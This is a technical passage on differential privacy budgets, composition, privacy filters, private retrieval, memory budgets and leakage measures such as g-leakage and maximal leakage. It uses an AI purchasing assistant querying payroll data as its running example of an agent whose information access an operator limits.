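If the assistant repeatedly asks for the same count, it can learn more from the new answers, because the tool draws fresh noise each time and the average of the answers approaches the true count. With 10,000 answers at ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average falls from 14 to 0.14. Under what Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever method the tool uses.

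A privacy budget is a limit on the total ε, which the basic composition theorem bounds by adding up the ε of each query. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1, because the probability of a series of ten answers is a product of ten factors, and changing Ana's record multiplies or divides each factor by at most e^0.1. The bound holds even if the assistant chooses each query after reading the previous answer, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier answers.

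Reed and Pierce also give a rule, taken from earlier work by McSherry, that two queries at ε together use only ε of the privacy budget, not 2ε, if they depend on different people's records. The payroll tool could therefore publish a noisy pay band for each of the 1,000 employees at ε = 1, and the whole release would use only 1 from the budget, because each person's record affects only one entry.

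For long series of queries, the advanced composition theorem often gives a lower total. For k queries with the same ε and δ, Rogers and colleagues state it as

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂)), total δ = kδ + δ̂,

where the operator may choose any δ̂ above zero. The saving comes from the fact that one answer may point towards Ana's true band and the next away from it, so the evidence partly cancels out. The price is the extra chance of failure δ̂. The table uses pure queries and δ̂ = one in a million.

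| Queries | ε for each | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.26 |

The basic sum gives the better bound for ten queries, but when queries are many and small, the advanced theorem allows far more of them within the same budget. An agent that can make thousands of calls in an afternoon would benefit a lot from the advanced theorem, but the operator has to decide whether the added δ̂ is acceptable.

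### Filters and odometers

Both theorems let the agent choose its queries as it goes, but only if the number of queries and the ε of each are fixed in advance. An agent rarely works like that. It might keep asking until a count exceeds a threshold, or use a large ε to follow up on an interesting answer. Rogers and colleagues point out that in such cases it isn't clear what the ε of the whole interaction is, and they define two tools to deal with this.

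A privacy filter enforces a budget set beforehand. Before each query, it adds the query's ε and δ values to the list of those already used and returns either "continue" or "halt". The whole interaction then satisfies differential privacy at the preset budget, however the agent chose its queries. A privacy odometer has no preset budget. After each query, it reports an upper limit on the privacy loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of the reported limits are correct. The odometer resembles the running total in L3M's read meter.

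Simple addition works for both filters and odometers. If the assistant has a budget of ε = 1 and has used 0.9, a filter allows another query at 0.1 and refuses one at 0.2. Rogers and colleagues show that substituting the agent's actual choices into the advanced composition formula is not valid. They construct a filter that matches the advanced composition theorem up to constant factors. They also prove that in some cases no odometer can do as well, though theirs is worse by a factor of at most about √(log log n) for n records, which grows extremely slowly. An odometer's task is harder because its report must be right whenever the agent stops, including when the loss happens to be high.

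More recent work has narrowed the gap between these tools and ordinary composition. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, summarise which filters cost nothing extra compared with fixing everything in advance. The pure ε filter is one of them. Another uses Gaussian differential privacy, which describes a tool by a number μ. Telling two neighbouring tables apart from its answers must be at least as hard as telling a standard bell curve from one shifted by μ. These numbers combine as

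total μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …),

so 100 queries at μ = 0.1 cost 1 in total, even if the agent chooses each μ along the way.

The exception is the most precise method, which records the full distribution of each query's privacy loss instead of a single number. Regehr and colleagues show that a filter based on it can let an adaptive agent exceed an (ε, δ) budget. They also show that the interaction still satisfies (χε, χδ)-differential privacy, where χ grows only as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. For an operator who wants a guarantee that is easy to state and check, adding up pure ε values is probably the better choice, though it stops the agent sooner.

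Dwork and Roth warn that refusing a dangerous query may itself reveal something, just as a "blocked by policy" message can reveal a secret in taint tracking. The filters of Rogers and colleagues avoid this problem because whether they halt depends only on the ε and δ values, which the assistant chose based on answers it had already seen. A "halt" message therefore gives the assistant no new information about anyone's pay.

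### Reading the cost from the program

Before running a query, an operator can also calculate how much of the privacy budget it will use. Reed and Pierce's programming language, Fuzz, has a type system for this. Its types limit how strongly a secret can affect an output, whereas the types in Volpano and colleagues' system record whether the secret can affect the output at all.

Fuzz's type checker tracks the sensitivity of functions. A function has sensitivity c if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most c times that amount. Doubling a number has sensitivity 2. Squaring has no finite sensitivity, because the effect of a small change grows with the number. If a program uses the same input twice, the checker adds the two sensitivities. Selecting the rows of a database that pass some test has sensitivity 1, and so does counting them. A program that selects, counts and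 then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε therefore has a type that guarantees ε-differential privacy. A program whose type has a 3 in front of the database uses 3ε of the privacy budget.

Reed and Pierce apply this to k-means, a method that sorts points into groups around k centres and improves the centres in rounds. Each round needs three noisy results for every group: two sums of coordinates and a count. Each point belongs to only one group, so a round uses 3ε of the privacy budget however many groups there are, and the program's type shows this. An agent could write such a program itself, and the checker would calculate how much of the budget it would use without giving the agent any data.

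Endless loops can leak data in Fuzz too. One of Reed and Pierce's remedies is to limit the time the program spends on each record and leave out any record that exceeds the limit. Fuzz handles only pure differential privacy, as Toro, Darais and colleagues (2023) note in *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy*.

### From one person to the whole table

A budget of ε = 1 limits the assistant's guess about Ana to at most 15.3%, but the assistant may try to learn about all 1,000 employees. In *Differential Privacy*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) calculate how much it could learn about everyone together. They measure this by min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which an answer raises the chance of guessing a secret in one try. One bit of leakage doubles that chance.

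Let the table hold u people, each with one of v equally likely values, so that a blind guess at the whole table is right with probability 1/v^u. A companion paper, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), derives the bound in four steps:

1. Treat each answer as a guess at the whole table. The symmetry of the problem allows the proof to assume that the guess is right with the same probability, a, for every table.
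2. Fix the true table and take another one that differs from it in d people's values. If that other table were the true one, the tool would name it with probability a. Changing d records divides this by at most e^(εd), so the tool names it with probability at least a·e^(−εd) under the table that is in fact true.
3. The number of tables that differ in exactly d people is C(u,d)(v−1)^d, where C(u,d) is the number of ways to choose d people out of u.
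4. The probabilities of all the guesses can't exceed 1 in total, so a × Σ C(u,d)(v−1)^d e^(−εd) ≤ 1. By the binomial theorem, the sum equals (1 + (v−1)e^(−ε))^u.

Rearranging gives a ≤ (e^ε/(v−1+e^ε))^u. Dividing by the blind guess and taking the logarithm gives

leakage ≤ u log₂(v e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε)) bits.

Alvim and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any prior beliefs and that some ε-private tool reaches it when all tables are equally likely. With u = 1, the bound limits what the assistant can learn about one person whose value is equally likely to be any of the v possible values. The next table shows both versions applied to the payroll, with u = 1,000 and v = 16.

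| ε | Best guess about one person | Bits about one person | Bits about the whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.13 | 135 |
| 1 | 15.3% | 1.30 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 57.2% | 3.20 | 3,195 |
| 5 | 90.8% | 3.86 | 3,861 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.00 | 3,999 |

At ε = 10 the budget barely limits what the assistant can learn, since it could become almost certain of anyone's pay band. Renewing a smaller budget can have the same effect. If an operator gives the assistant a new budget of ε = 1 every Monday and the assistant keeps its notes, the total reaches 10 after ten weeks.

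The 1,296 bits at ε = 1 measure how much the release can improve guessing, not mutual information. For each employee, the tool that reaches this bound publishes the true band with probability 15.3% and each of the other 15 bands with probability 5.6%. An assistant that believes every entry will be correct for 153 people on average, compared with 62.5 for blind guessing. The mutual information for the whole release is only about 74 bits. By either measure, a table with twice as many people can leak twice as much at the same ε.

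Limiting the number of possible answers reduces the total much more. Alvim and colleagues show that with 16 possible answers, the bound for a large table falls to about log₂ 16, or 4 bits, as in the earlier calculation for answers from a fixed list. But a limit on bits can't replace ε. An exact answer to "Is Ana in the top eight bands?" carries only 1 bit, yet it violates differential privacy for every finite ε, because "yes" is certain under one table and impossible under its neighbour. An operator needs both limits to control the total and each person's share of it.

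### What the budget allows by design

Alvim and colleagues note that differential privacy deliberately lets some information out, because a query that revealed nothing would be useless. It is meant to release facts about populations. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, and the insurer knows more about his health than before. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a leak. In Dwork's (2011) version of the example, a smoker named Mary may also benefit, because the finding leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

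The same thing can happen with pay. So far the example has treated employees' pay bands as independent of each other, but real pay depends on the job. Suppose the company has 200 senior buyers, 196 of them in band 12, and the assistant knows from the mailbox that Ana is a senior buyer. It asks how many senior buyers are in band 12, at ε = 1. The answer will be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time, so the assistant can be roughly 98% sure of Ana's band.

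This is consistent with the 15.3% limit, which assumed that other people's pay gives no information about Ana's. If her record had been different, the exact count would have been 195 instead of 196, and the assistant would have drawn almost the same conclusion. Differential privacy compares what happens with Ana's true record to what happens with a different one. If Ana cares only that the assistant knows her pay, what matters to her is a comparison that differential privacy doesn't make, between an assistant that has seen the answer and one that hasn't.

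### Why no useful release can rule this out

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stronger goal that access to a database should not let anybody learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor prove that no useful database can achieve this in general. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody who has read that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height. The remark alone reveals little, and Gross doesn't have to be in the database.

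The proof turns this into a general recipe. If a release is useful, the analyst learns a list of answers, w, that they couldn't have predicted. Someone who knows the data picks a sensitive fact y, written as a string of bits. They then compute an equally long string r from w, using a method that makes r look almost random to anyone who doesn't know w. Finally they publish the hint

z = y ⊕ r,

where ⊕ flips each bit of y for which r has a 1. The hint alone is practically useless, and so, by assumption, is the release. An analyst with both can compute r from w and recover y. It is the masked payroll table again, with the release in place of the random numbers. Adding noise to the release doesn't help, because there are methods that extract the same r from any list of answers close enough to w.

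The recipe requires w to contain enough uncertainty, which in the simplest version means at least three times the length of the secret plus a margin. It also requires a helper who already knows the secret, and Dwork and Naor call the resulting adversary "arguably contrived". The theorem proves that a revealing hint exists for every useful release, but not that the assistant is likely to find one. Still, people write remarks like the one about Gross's height in ordinary emails, and an agent that reads the whole mailbox and retains everything it reads is better placed than most analysts to come across one.

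Encryption can meet a goal much like Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. In data analysis, as Dwork points out, the analyst and the adversary are the same party. An operator may want the purchasing assistant to learn about salaries in general but not about Ana's, yet the same information that makes the answers useful to the assistant can also be combined with a hint to reveal her salary.

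### Private answers and general knowledge

Differential privacy can even make an agent's general knowledge more reliable. An analyst who chooses each new question after seeing earlier answers is likely to find patterns that hold only by chance in that dataset. If the assistant tests thousands of rules about pay, such as "people who joined in March are paid more", some will fit these 1,000 employees but not other people. Rogers and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dwork and others that uses differential privacy to guard against this. When no answer depends much on any one record, an agent can't fit its conclusions closely to the people in the data, so its findings tend to hold for the wider population they came from. The composition theorems extend this protection to questions the agent chooses based on earlier answers.

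More data also improves the agent's general knowledge without using more of the budget. The noise in a count depends on ε, not on the size of the table. At ε = 0.1, an error of 30 people is 3% of a company with 1,000 employees and 0.003% of a database with a million people. Ana has the same protection in both, but the assistant learns the share of people in the top four bands 1,000 times more precisely from the larger one. A small ε therefore limits what an agent can learn from each record, but not how much it can learn in total.

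## Privacy budgets in agents that query, retrieve and remember

ε limits what an observer can learn only if the observer sees the noisy answers and not the data behind them. For an AI agent, this depends on where the noise is added. If the payroll tool adds noise before its answer enters the purchasing assistant's context, ε limits what the assistant can learn about Ana, and what anyone else can learn about her from the assistant. If the assistant reads the exact payroll table and a later step randomises its emails, ε limits only what the recipients can learn. The assistant still has everyone's pay band in its context and can use it in any decision that doesn't pass through that step.

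Developers call both arrangements differentially private. To tell whether a budget limits what the agent itself can learn, an operator has to check what the model reads and whether the software adds the noise before the model reads it.

### A query budget in use

Clean Rooms, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets companies analyse each other's data without handing over the raw tables. With differential privacy turned on, it adds noise to each result when the query runs, so neither the company asking nor an AI agent running its queries would see the exact figure. In an example from AWS's *Custom analysis rule with differential privacy*, Company A wants to know whether advertising on Company B's site raised its sales. B, which holds the viewing records, turns on differential privacy and names the column that identifies people, here a scrambled form of their email addresses. A can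 then ask for counts, sums, averages and standard deviations, but not for anyone's row.

AWS's *Differential privacy policy* describes two settings that B uses to control the budget. The first is the privacy budget itself, an ε shared by all of B's protected tables because the same person may appear in several of them. The second is the noise added per query, which B sets as the number of people whose contributions it should hide. More noise makes each answer less accurate but uses up the budget more slowly, so A can run more queries. A gauge shows roughly how many remain. When the budget is gone, A can't run another query until B raises or renews it. B can raise the budget at any time but can't lower it once A has started.

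AWS also advises data owners to assume that whoever runs the queries is trying to extract data about individuals, possibly together with the other data providers. An operator limiting an agent can assume the same of the agent without having to judge its intentions.

In October 2025, AWS added data access budgets to Clean Rooms (AWS, 2025). These limit how many times a partner may analyse a table or use it to train or run a model, and they do not use ε. Each analysis uses the same amount of the budget, however much it reveals, so the budget limits how often an agent can use the data rather than what it learns.

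### Private retrieval: an answer by vote

Counts and averages suit tables, but agents mostly read text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the documents most relevant to a question and puts them in a model's context. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, showed how to make the answer differentially private. Suppose each employee has written one review of their office chair, some of which mention back injuries, and the assistant asks a retrieval tool which chair is the least comfortable. With 40 voting groups, the tool would work like this:

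1. It retrieves the 200 most relevant reviews and splits them at random into 40 groups of five.
2. It runs a language model once on each group, and each run proposes the next token of the answer.
3. It counts the votes, adds noise and releases the winning token.
4. It adds that token to the answer so far and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answer is complete.

Changing one review changes at most one vote per token. If 30 groups vote for the same chair, the noise is unlikely to change the result, but an injury that only one review mentions gets at most one vote. The split into groups has to be random because, if it followed rank, removing the top-ranked review would move every later review up a place and could change many groups.

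Each vote uses some of the budget, so a long answer can use it up. In an example from Koga and colleagues, the model is asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and the budget can run out after "The Great Gatsby is a". The model could have written those words without any documents, and needed the documents only for "novel". Their improved version therefore also runs the model without documents. If a noisy test shows that the voters mostly agree with that run, the tool releases its token and doesn't use budget on a vote. In a version of this method without δ, five tokens chosen by vote, each at ε = 2, use a total of 10, whether the answer has 20 words or 200.

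These budget-saving tests also use some of the budget. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) proposes using public information to decide when the private documents are necessary. Voting is also slow, because the model must run once per group for every token. On legal texts, *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) measured 259 seconds per answer for the improved voting method and 8 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

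Whether this method limits what an agent learns depends on which model counts as the agent. The voters read the original reviews, so ε doesn't limit what they learn. It does limit a purchasing assistant that calls the tool and sees only the finished answer, as long as the assistant can't later open the voters' memory or files. FIDES can similarly keep a planner from reading what its quarantined model reads. If a developer builds the voting into the assistant, the assistant reads all the reviews, and ε limits only what the people it talks to can learn about them.

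### From one answer to a running service

Koga and colleagues' guarantee covers one answer, but an agent may ask hundreds of questions. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, October 2026) surveys how private retrieval systems account for repeated questions and finds that the same ε can describe very different amounts of protection. The table compares three approaches, each at a stated ε of 10, for an agent that asks 100 questions.

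| Approach | When it uses the budget | Bound on total ε | What the answering model reads | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | With every answer | 1,000 | Original documents | Nothing, until the operator stops it |
| A budget for each document | When a document is relevant enough | 10 | Original documents | Documents that earlier questions used up |
| A private synthetic collection | Once, before the first question | 10 | Artificial documents | Details missing from the artificial documents |

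The bound of 1,000 for private answers is the sum of the ε values of the individual answers. The advanced composition theorem doesn't lower it, because the theorem improves on simple addition only when each answer's ε is below about 0.69. Zhang calculates that even the best possible general bound would be less than 0.001 lower. The actual leak may be much smaller, but none of the surveyed papers with per-answer guarantees proves a better bound for the whole series.

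*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach by giving each document its own privacy budget. The system draws on a document's budget only when the document's relevance to a question passes a threshold, and stops using the document when its budget runs out. In the main tests, each document's budget covered only one use. With a total ε of 10 for 100 questions, the system usually gave more correct answers than the same models without documents. When the privacy loss of every answer was counted separately, similar accuracy required a total ε above 1,000. The three models had only 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, so the gain could differ for the much stronger models in current agents.

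This approach may suit agents poorly because they often investigate one subject with a series of follow-up questions, which would quickly use up the privacy budgets of the documents they need most. Zhang calculates that if each document can be used only once and is relevant to 1% of questions, it has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions. If it is relevant to a quarter of them, the number falls to fewer than three. Wu and colleagues note that when a user repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest reusing earlier answers, which uses no more of the budget, and an agent that keeps notes could do this easily.

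Another version spends part of the privacy budget on choosing a better threshold for each question. For chains of related questions, this raised the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant from 17.6% to 40.7%.

The synthetic collection is the only approach in the table that limits what the answering model can learn. DP-SynRAG, one of the systems that Zhang discusses, writes artificial documents from noisy summaries of groups of real ones. An agent that reads only the artificial documents can ask any number of questions without raising ε. For an operator who wants to limit the agent, this is probably the best of the three approaches, provided the agent needs only facts that many documents share. DP-KSA, a system in the survey, also limits what the answering model can learn, by giving it keywords chosen with differential privacy instead of the documents.

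Zhang adds that a guarantee covers only the outputs a system counts, but many agents also show their sources. If the chair tool displays Ana's review whenever it uses the review, an observer can tell that it is in the collection. Like an exact yes-or-no answer about Ana's pay, this breaks the guarantee for every finite ε unless δ = 1, which protects nobody.

Tests with simulated attackers can't establish how much protection ε = 10 gives. Wu and colleagues' attacker asked 30 questions about a document to find out whether it was in the collection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored about 0.6 without protection and 0.5 with it. But Zhang shows that the guarantee at ε = 10 would allow a score of 0.99995, so the budget doesn't guarantee the low score, which is specific to this attack and collection. Zhang found no justification based on real deployments for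 the popular choice of 10, and concludes that it reflects the point at which the methods start to be useful.

### The randomness a model already has

A language model that chooses its words partly at random adds a kind of noise anyway. In March 2026, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, worked out when this gives a privacy guarantee. The model assigns each possible next token a score and picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. If changing one record shifts every score by at most Δ, the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). One factor of e^(Δ/T) comes from the token's own score, and the other from the total that turns the scores into probabilities. For a message of L tokens, the costs add up to

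ε ≤ 2ΔL/T.

With Δ = 0.5 and temperature T = 1, the bound is ε = 20 for a 20-token reply and ε = 200 for a 200-token reply. The operator would have to raise the temperature to 200 to lower the longer reply's bound to ε = 1, and the model would then choose its tokens almost uniformly at random.

The bound also assumes that Δ is known and small, which is doubtful when a record contains the answer. If the assistant's context lists Ana's pay band and somebody asks for it, changing that one row can raise the probability of the correct number from almost zero to almost one. The proof requires sampling from all tokens, so it doesn't cover the common practice of excluding unlikely ones.

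Yang and Zhu tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with two lists of cybersecurity incidents that differed in one record. They drew 250 replies of 2, 5 or 10 tokens at each of several temperatures. The estimated leakage generally fell as the temperature rose, and so did their measure of the replies' usefulness. This supports the direction of the formula, but agents write much longer replies than the ones tested. By the placement test, temperature doesn't limit the agent, because the model has read the whole database before it makes any random choice.

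### Budgets for memory

An agent that remembers its user can reveal a fact gradually without stating it. *DP-MemView* (2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. Each suggestion is harmless on its own, but if they all avoid sugar, the app can infer a medical condition. DP-MemView therefore sets a budget for each attribute, such as health, over the whole series of exchanges. It makes a partly random choice among prewritten public descriptions, favouring those that fit the user, and gives the model the chosen description instead of the stored memories. Each choice uses up some of the budget of every attribute that influenced it. If any of those attributes has too little budget left, the model gets a generic description.

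The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, November 2026) reports a test with 16 queries and artificial memories. An auditor used the agent's responses to try to tell two users' histories apart.

| What the model receives | Auditor's score (0.5 is guessing) | Usefulness of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Memories relevant to the type of task | 0.832 | 0.524 |
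| Placeholders for protected memories | 0.500 | 0.386 |
| DP-MemView, with ε = 2 per attribute | 0.490 | 0.506 |

DP-MemView kept most of the usefulness while the auditor did no better than chance. The answering model sees only the chosen descriptions, so ε limits what it can learn from memory, but doesn't limit what the software that chooses the descriptions can learn, or a model that took part in the original conversation.

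Lin and colleagues focus mainly on agents that also rewrite their own instructions in response to feedback. They trace how such an agent uses one private fact, that evening appointments don't suit the user. The agent writes four candidate prompts, using up to eight private calls for each prompt. In each call, groups of the user's records vote on one token, as in private retrieval. The agent then picks a prompt and reads its memory twice to book an appointment.

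| Step | Cost in ε |
|---|---|
| Writing the prompts: 4 × 8 calls at 0.025 | 0.80 |
| Choosing one of them | 0.30 |
| Two memory reads at 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.60 |

The privacy losses add up, including those from rejected attempts, because the same fact can influence every step. At ε = 1.60, an observer who sees the final prompt and the booking could go from 50% to about 83% sure of the restriction, apart from a δ of less than one in a million. The budget is tight, since eight tokens make a very short prompt. Four prompts of 100 tokens each, at the same rate, would use ε = 10 before the agent had chosen one or read its memory.

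This calculation is for an imagined agent and holds only if everything the observer sees comes from the counted steps. The local software that casts the votes and reads the memory knows the restriction, so ε doesn't limit what that software can learn. It does limit what a remote model can learn if the model receives only the finished prompt and the chosen descriptions. If the booking software also checks the exact restriction before choosing a time, the observer can learn the restriction from the booking, and the total of 1.60 no longer accounts for everything the observer sees.

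### What one unit of privacy covers

All these budgets depend on what counts as one change to the data. Wu and colleagues protect a single document. Zhang notes that ε = 10 per document guarantees only ε = 200 for a patient with 20 records in the collection. The guarantee can weaken further when δ isn't zero. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per document, the general bound on δ for somebody with two documents is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

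Clean Rooms comes closer to protecting people, because it groups rows by a user identifier. But if the identifier is an email address, someone with two addresses may count as two people. Running time can also weaken protection for a whole person. Ghazi and Ratliff point out in *On User-Level Differential Privacy and Timing Attacks* that one person may contribute any number of records, so removing that person can change a program's running time by any amount. An agent that sees time stamps could notice the difference.

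Protecting more preferences together under the same privacy budget requires more noise. Lin and colleagues trained a simple predictor of users' preferences with ε = 16. On artificial profiles, it was right 79.1% of the time when the budget covered one recorded preference and 57.2% when it covered 16 together. On real film ratings, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 50.2%, which is about as good as guessing.

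For the sealed bids, the natural unit to protect is a whole supplier, and there may be only three. If each bid is between zero and $1.2 million and the assistant asks for the average, changing one bid can move the result by up to $400,000. At ε = 1, the noise will often be larger than that. Careful accounting can't fix this, because an average of three bids is mostly information about individual suppliers.

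A data owner could also let each person choose their own ε. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) compares this with a simpler rule that picks one ε and leaves out everyone who wants stronger protection. For estimating an average with two levels of protection, the simpler rule's mean squared error is at most four times that of the best known personalised method, and usually much closer. The simpler rule is also easier to explain and audit. But the comparison assumes that people's choices are unrelated to their data, and in salary data, the people who want the most privacy may well be the highest paid.

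### Renewing a budget

AWS lets data owners renew the budget every calendar month but warns that this allows "arbitrary amounts of information to be revealed" about rows that a partner queries month after month. It recommends renewal only for those who regularly bring in new data. The payroll table changes little each month, so it's a poor candidate for renewal. Lin and colleagues likewise point out that a user who consents to a new period of data use doesn't undo the privacy loss from the old one.

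Giving an agent a new budget once its memory has been erased is reasonable with respect to what the agent itself can still use, but not with respect to people who kept its earlier messages. Erasing everything is also difficult. Lin and colleagues describe a test with 200 pairs of artificial profiles in which deleting only the original memory left the fact recoverable in 73.5% of cases, because summaries and other notes still contained it. Deleting everything derived from the memory reduced this to zero, but only because the test had a complete record of which items were derived from which. In one of their tests, where half of that record was missing in continuous gaps, the clean-up missed 79% of the derived items.

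### When the task needs one exact record

Noise defeats the purpose of tasks that depend on a single record. To send a parcel to Ana, for example, the assistant needs her exact address. Clean Rooms doesn't allow such a query. Noise can also cause errors in decisions that only sort people into broad groups. In one set of results from *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), the share of cases in the wrong risk class rose from 0.6% at ε = 5 to 15.7% at ε = 0.1. The best of the nine methods compared kept it to 3.6%, which might be acceptable for a survey but not for a patient's treatment.

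The problem is worse for personal agents, whose purpose is to treat users differently. Lin and colleagues consider what would happen if their booking agent must never choose an evening for the user with the restriction. Differential privacy then requires that it almost never choose an evening for a user without the restriction either, because

Pr[evening | no restriction] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ.

With the example's δ, such a user would get an evening appointment less than once in a million bookings. A larger ε wouldn't help, because it only scales a probability of zero.

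The operator needs a different tool for these tasks. Ordinary software can put Ana's address on the parcel without showing it to the assistant, as FIDES does with variables. If the assistant must read the address, the operator can deliberately release that one record and count the bits released. The privacy budget no longer protects Ana's address from the assistant, but it can still protect the other 999 employees, as long as her record reveals nothing about theirs.

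## How useful a limited amount of information can be

A cap on bits limits an agent's power only if the bits track what the agent can do with them. Mutual information, the usual measure, can track this badly, as Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, show with an example they credit to Smith. Suppose the company's payment system has a random 64-bit key, and the operator may give the purchasing assistant one of two tools:

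- The prefix tool returns the first 9 bits of the key.
- The all-or-nothing tool returns the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise returns the number 1.

The all-or-nothing tool reveals the entire key one time in eight. After the prefix tool's reply, 2⁵⁵ keys are still possible, so the assistant's chance of guessing the right one is about one in 36 quadrillion. Yet an operator who compared the tools by mutual information would choose the all-or-nothing tool as slightly safer, because the mutual information between the key and the reply is about 8.17 bits for that tool and 9 bits for the prefix tool.

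The numbers are so close because mutual information is an average. The all-or-nothing tool reveals all 64 bits of the key an eighth of the time, which averages to 8 bits. The rest of the time it replies "1", which rules out the keys divisible by 8 and adds the other 0.17 bits. An average of 8 bits can therefore describe a tool that leaks a little every time or one that occasionally leaks the whole key.

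### What each action is worth

To compare the tools properly, the operator has to say what the assistant could gain. Alvim and others introduced gain functions for this purpose in 2012, and *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) develops the theory further. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value to the observer of taking action w when the secret is x. The action may be a guess at all or part of the secret, or something else, such as placing an order.

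Let π(x) be the probability that the observer gives to each secret beforehand, and P(y|x) the probability of reply y when the secret is x. An observer who always picks the best action can expect

gain before = max over w of Σₓ π(x) g(w, x),

gain after = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ π(x) P(y|x) g(w, x).

The second formula lets the observer choose a different action for each reply. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two gains, so a g-leakage of 1 bit means the reply doubles the expected gain.

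The same reply can have a different g-leakage for each purpose. For example, if the payroll tool tells the assistant whether Ana is in the top eight of the 16 pay bands, the reply carries exactly 1 bit of mutual information.

| What the assistant wants to do | Chance before | Average chance after | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Ana's exact band | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 bit |
| Name a band no more than one away from hers | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1 bit |
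| Say whether she is in the top four | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The reply doesn't make the assistant more accurate on the last task. Without it, the assistant would answer "no" and be right three times in four. If the assistant learns that Ana is in the bottom half, "no" is certain to be right, but if she is in the top half, either answer has an even chance of being right. The two cases are equally likely, so the assistant is still right three times in four on average.

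### The largest possible factor

An operator rarely knows what an agent will want to do with a secret, so a useful limit has to hold for every gain function at once. Issa and colleagues supply one with maximal leakage. They define it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a reply can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret, and they prove that it has a simple formula:

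maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x).

Maximal leakage is found by taking the highest probability that any secret gives each possible reply, adding these up, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. If the tool uses no randomness, each possible reply is certain for some secret, so the sum is the number of possible replies. The prefix tool has 512 possible replies, which gives 9 bits, and the all-or-nothing tool has 2⁶¹ + 1, which gives 61 bits. Maximal leakage is therefore 52 bits higher for the all-or-nothing tool, whereas mutual information put the two tools less than one bit apart and in the wrong order.

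Issa and colleagues then prove that a maximal leakage of L bits raises the expected gain by a factor of at most 2ᴸ, for every gain function that is never negative. The proof is short:

1. Start from the formula for the gain after the reply, and replace each P(y|x) with m(y), the highest probability that any secret gives to reply y. Since no gain is negative, this can only increase the total.
2. Because m(y) doesn't depend on x, it can move outside the inner sum. What remains inside is the gain before the reply.
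3. The gain after the reply is therefore at most Σ_y m(y) times the gain before it, and Σ_y m(y) is 2ᴸ.

If a tool has N possible replies, an agent without the tool could guess one at random and act on it. The guess would be right with probability 1/N, and a wrong guess would lose nothing because gains are never negative. The agent can therefore expect at least 1/N of the gain it would expect with the tool.

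So a bit cap does limit usefulness if it limits the number of possible replies. If the tool gives the assistant 20 bits about the 64-bit key, the assistant's chance of guessing the key is at most about one in 18 trillion, however the tool chooses those bits. The limit doesn't depend on the assistant's prior probabilities, except for which secrets it considers possible. Issa and colleagues show that the limit also holds if the assistant makes several guesses, settles for an approximate answer, or decides what to guess only after reading the reply. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends it to observers whose reward depends on how much probability they gave to the right answer, as a forecaster's might.

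A limit on mutual information gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example, where the tool answers the top-eight question truthfully nine times in ten, the answer carried 0.53 bits of mutual information. Its maximal leakage is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, which matches the 1.8-fold rise in the assistant's chance of naming Ana's band. If the tool is truthful only 51% of the time, maximal leakage is about 100 times the mutual information. Issa and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit.

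The 4-nat ADLER budget discussed earlier limits average leakage, so it allows up to a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code. A 4-nat limit on maximal leakage would allow at most a 55-in-a-million chance. The differential privacy bound of 1.30 bits per person at ε = 1 is a bound on maximal leakage, so if Ana's pay is independent of other people's, no use of her pay band can become more than about 2.45 times as profitable.

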